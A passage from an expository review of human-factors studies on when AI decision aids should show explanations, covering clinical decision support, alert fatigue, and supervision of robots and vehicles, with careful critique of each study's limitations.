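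If a hospital hid the explanation until a clinician disagreed with the tool, clinicians would have no explanation when they agreed (a median of 48 seconds) and would have one when they disagreed (84 seconds). Both times are slower than those for the same decision under the opposite condition. If clinicians agreed with the tool on eight patients out of ten, roughly as they did here, the average would be about 55 seconds per patient, compared with 47 if the explanation were always visible and 51 if there were none. Averaging medians is crude, but it shows that reserving explanations for disagreements could be the slowest of the three arrangements.

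The same would apply to a "why?" button if people mostly pressed it when they doubted the advice, as they seem to have done with the similarity scores in the face-matching experiment.

These times are weak evidence that explanations speed up agreement. Everyone saw the patients in the same order, so people may have agreed faster with explanations because they had practised or were losing interest. Nine of the 23 spent less than six minutes in total on the ten patients. The significance test also treats decisions as independent, although each person made several. If practice explains the ten-second difference, hiding explanations from clinicians who agree with the AI would not slow them down.

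"Agreement" here also means that the final decision matched the advice. A clinician who doubted the advice at first but was persuaded by the charts counts as agreeing, so the explanation could have changed which decisions were classed as agreement or disagreement. A randomised experiment that recorded a first opinion before showing the advice would avoid this problem, though asking for that opinion would itself take time.

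Slower decisions may be worthwhile when the tool is wrong. Wysocki and colleagues included two patients whom CORONET wrongly recommended discharging because it assesses only the severity of COVID-19, not emergencies caused by cancer or its treatment. Of the 23 clinicians, 15 wrongly discharged the first patient when they had only the score, and 11 wrongly discharged the second when they had the explanation. The patients had different problems, so the explanation may not have caused the improvement.

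A system that showed explanations only after a disagreement would have shown none to the clinicians who accepted those discharges. The always-on explanation was not a reliable safeguard here either, because its charts could cover only the factors CORONET used, and a clinician had to notice what was missing.

The clinicians' stated preferences poorly predicted their reactions. Before the task, 20 of the 23 wanted to know which features had contributed to a recommendation. Afterwards, about a third were more satisfied with the explained version and nearly a quarter were less so. Wysocki and colleagues asked whether the charts were easy to interpret but did not measure the effort of deciding, so their study tests the claim about time but not the one about mental effort.

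*Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026), a paper in the journal *Human Factors*, examines how explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency and diagnostic accuracy. Its title suggests that explanations can reduce efficiency. That would be a reason to try hiding them, but only a comparison with an on-demand version could show whether hiding them recovers the lost time.

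### Advice that clinicians have to look for

The best-known argument against making people request support comes from research on hospital software. *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto et al., 2005) reviewed 70 randomised trials of systems that give clinicians advice about individual patients. The trials covered about 6,000 clinicians and 130,000 patients, and 68% of the systems significantly improved practice. The success rate was 75% for systems that gave advice automatically and 0% for those that required clinicians to seek it out.

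The gap of 75 percentage points has a 95% interval from 37 to 84, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But judging by the percentages, clinicians had to seek out the advice in only six or seven of the trials. The trials also compared each system with ordinary care rather than with an automatic version of itself, so they can't rule out that those six or seven systems had other faults.

Providing advice automatically was one of four features that independently predicted success. The others were giving a recommendation rather than just an assessment, giving it when and where the clinician was deciding, and using a computer to produce it. Kawamoto and colleagues concluded that a good system must minimise the effort of receiving advice and acting on it. Gregor and Benbasat had reached a similar view about explanations six years earlier.

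Later evidence is less clear. *The effectiveness of computerized clinical guidelines in the process of care*, a review of a narrower group of systems, also linked success to automatic recommendations. But *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) analysed 162 randomised trials, more than twice as many as Kawamoto's team, and found that providing advice automatically did not significantly predict success. An accompanying editorial, *The road to effective clinical decision support*, called the evidence on what makes these systems effective "sorely lacking".

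Roshanov and colleagues also found that systems were less likely to succeed when their advice appeared inside electronic records or ordering software (odds ratio 0.37, 95% interval 0.17 to 0.80). They suspect alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many prompts that they start to ignore them all. By some estimates, clinicians override as many as 96% of alerts. Radiologists had the same complaint about false marks, and it supports hiding information that people seldom need.

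The two reviews can both be right, because advice has no effect if people don't see it or have learned to ignore it. This is a reason for a bank to display the rating automatically and keep the rest of the screen uncluttered, which is quite close to the on-demand design.

Kawamoto's comparison is weaker evidence for the claim about explanations than it first appears. Clinicians using the failed systems had to seek out the advice itself, while an officer with a "why?" button already has the advice and asks only for the explanation.

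Kawamoto and colleagues also recorded whether each system gave its reasoning, separately from whether its advice was automatic, but giving it was not one of the four independent predictors of success. In trials that tested single features directly, adding references to support the recommendations made little difference. This agrees with the small average benefit of explanations in Haag's meta-analysis.

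Some clinical systems already separate advice from the reasons for it. In *Quality Improvement in Pediatric Head Trauma with PECARN Rules Implementation*, doctors treating children with head injuries could open a decision tool before ordering a CT scan, and the software prompted them to complete it if they ordered one. Doctors could also view the evidence behind the tool's rules. The researchers credit the tool's success to the four features Kawamoto's team had identified. However, they did not compare it with a version without the evidence, so the evidence may have added little.

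Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of another system, which displayed a slowly flashing icon when a family doctor in New Zealand opened the record of a patient at risk of diabetes. Clicking the icon opened a short message suggesting a blood test, and the icon kept flashing until the doctor marked the screening as complete. The reminder was automatic, but doctors saw the message only if they clicked. A bank could similarly make its "why?" button flash on certain loans, although officers might stop noticing it if it flashed too often.

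"Success" in these reviews usually means that clinicians changed what they did, for example by ordering more of the recommended tests, not that their decisions were more accurate. An automatic prompt can be very effective at changing decisions and still make some of them worse. Roshanov's team describes a trial of an alert about a dangerous combination of an antibiotic and the blood thinner warfarin. Prescribers dropped the order 57% of the time with the alert, compared with 13% when a pharmacist phoned them. But the investigators stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

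### Supervising robots and vehicles

People who supervise robots often have to judge a robot's choices while events continue, so explanations compete with the task for their attention. *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots* (Negrilă, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, makes nearly the comparison the claim requires. Forty people supervised a firefighting robot. The baseline group always saw visual explanations of the robot's decisions, and the other group saw them only on request.

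The groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the robot or their satisfaction with its explanations. Negrilă also recorded how often people disagreed with the robot. The experiment has the right design to test the claim, but its outcomes did not include mental effort, decision time or accuracy.

The study was also small. If each group had 20 people, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of change. The result makes it unlikely that people strongly disliked having to ask, but the study could have missed a moderate preference either way.

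*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) measured mental effort, decision time and accuracy, but participants had no button for requesting explanations. The participants were 142 university students trained to choose the better of two uninhabited vehicles, such as drones, for each of 120 missions. The choice depended on how soon each vehicle would arrive, how easily it could be detected and how much fuel it would use, with these factors weighted differently for each mission.

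The software recommended a vehicle on half the missions, and it was right 82.5% of the time. One group of students saw no further information. A second group saw bar charts of each vehicle's final scores on the three criteria. A third saw the same charts with symbols and sums showing how the software had calculated the scores. When a recommendation was visible, the charts served as an always-on explanation.

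When given recommendations, students with either kind of chart chose the right vehicle on 91% of missions. The published averages imply about 85% for those without charts. The charts also slowed correct decisions, which took 17 seconds with them and roughly 14 without. Workload on the NASA-TLX did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.27).

This gain in accuracy is much larger than most experiments find, and a bank with explanations this useful would take a real risk by hiding them. The charts probably helped because students could check the software's sums against the map, much as people could follow a highlighted route through a maze.

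But the groups with charts had the extra task of reporting, after choosing a vehicle, whether the software's information had been accurate, and they then learned whether they were right. This gave them a reason to study the charts, one that ordinary users would not have, and it may have increased both the gain in accuracy and the time they took.

Students decided faster with the more detailed charts, which showed the calculations, than with the simpler ones (an average of 15.7 seconds against 19.9, across missions with and without recommendations). They also rated their workload lower with the detailed charts (52.9 against 59.3). The abstract's statement that increased information led to faster decisions and lower workload refers to this comparison between charts, though students decided more slowly with charts than without any.

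Gegoff and colleagues think the detailed version was quicker to use because its symbols were easy to take in. Students with the simpler charts may have had to work out for themselves which factors the software had included. Shortening an explanation can therefore slow people down if it removes the part that makes checking easy. As in the smartwatch experiment, the format of the explanation clearly affected decision time.

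Another way to reduce the load is to deliver the whole explanation in stages. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues tested this in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (2019), using a simulated rover collecting samples on Mars. Participants supervised its plan of 30 actions and flagged any that seemed questionable. They also had to solve three spatial puzzles, which made the work more demanding.

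The researchers had left some facts out of the instructions, such as the need to calibrate the rover's camera before it takes a picture. Without that fact, a sensible action could look like a mistake. The software used a model of what the person knew to predict the plan they would expect. It compared this plan with the rover's real plan, found the first action where the two differed, and supplied the missing fact just before that action. It then updated its model of the person and repeated the process.

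| How the explanation arrived | Actions judged correctly | Average number of actions flagged (2 were wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| In parts at random times | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| In parts, when relevant (three versions) | 85.2–87.2% | 4.9–5.3 |

People who received each part of the explanation when it was relevant were significantly more accurate than people who received it all at the start, and they reported a significantly lower workload on the NASA-TLX. Splitting the explanation at random made people less accurate than giving it all at once, so the benefit came from the timing rather than the smaller pieces. The benefit also didn't depend on leaving facts out, since people did better even with a well-timed version, one of three, that gave six facts where the explanation at the start gave five.

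Zakershahrak and colleagues recruited 150 people but analysed only 94, after removing those who failed to flag the two wrong actions. They wanted to exclude careless participants, but spotting those actions was also part of the task. The differences in accuracy therefore mostly reflect how often people suspected a sensible action, and the results can't show whether well-timed explanations help people notice real mistakes.

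This design was adaptive, since the software chose when to explain. A button for requesting explanations might provide some of the same benefit, because a supervisor who saw the rover do something confusing could ask about it immediately. But the supervisor would have to turn away from the puzzles to ask, and would get the explanation only after being confused.
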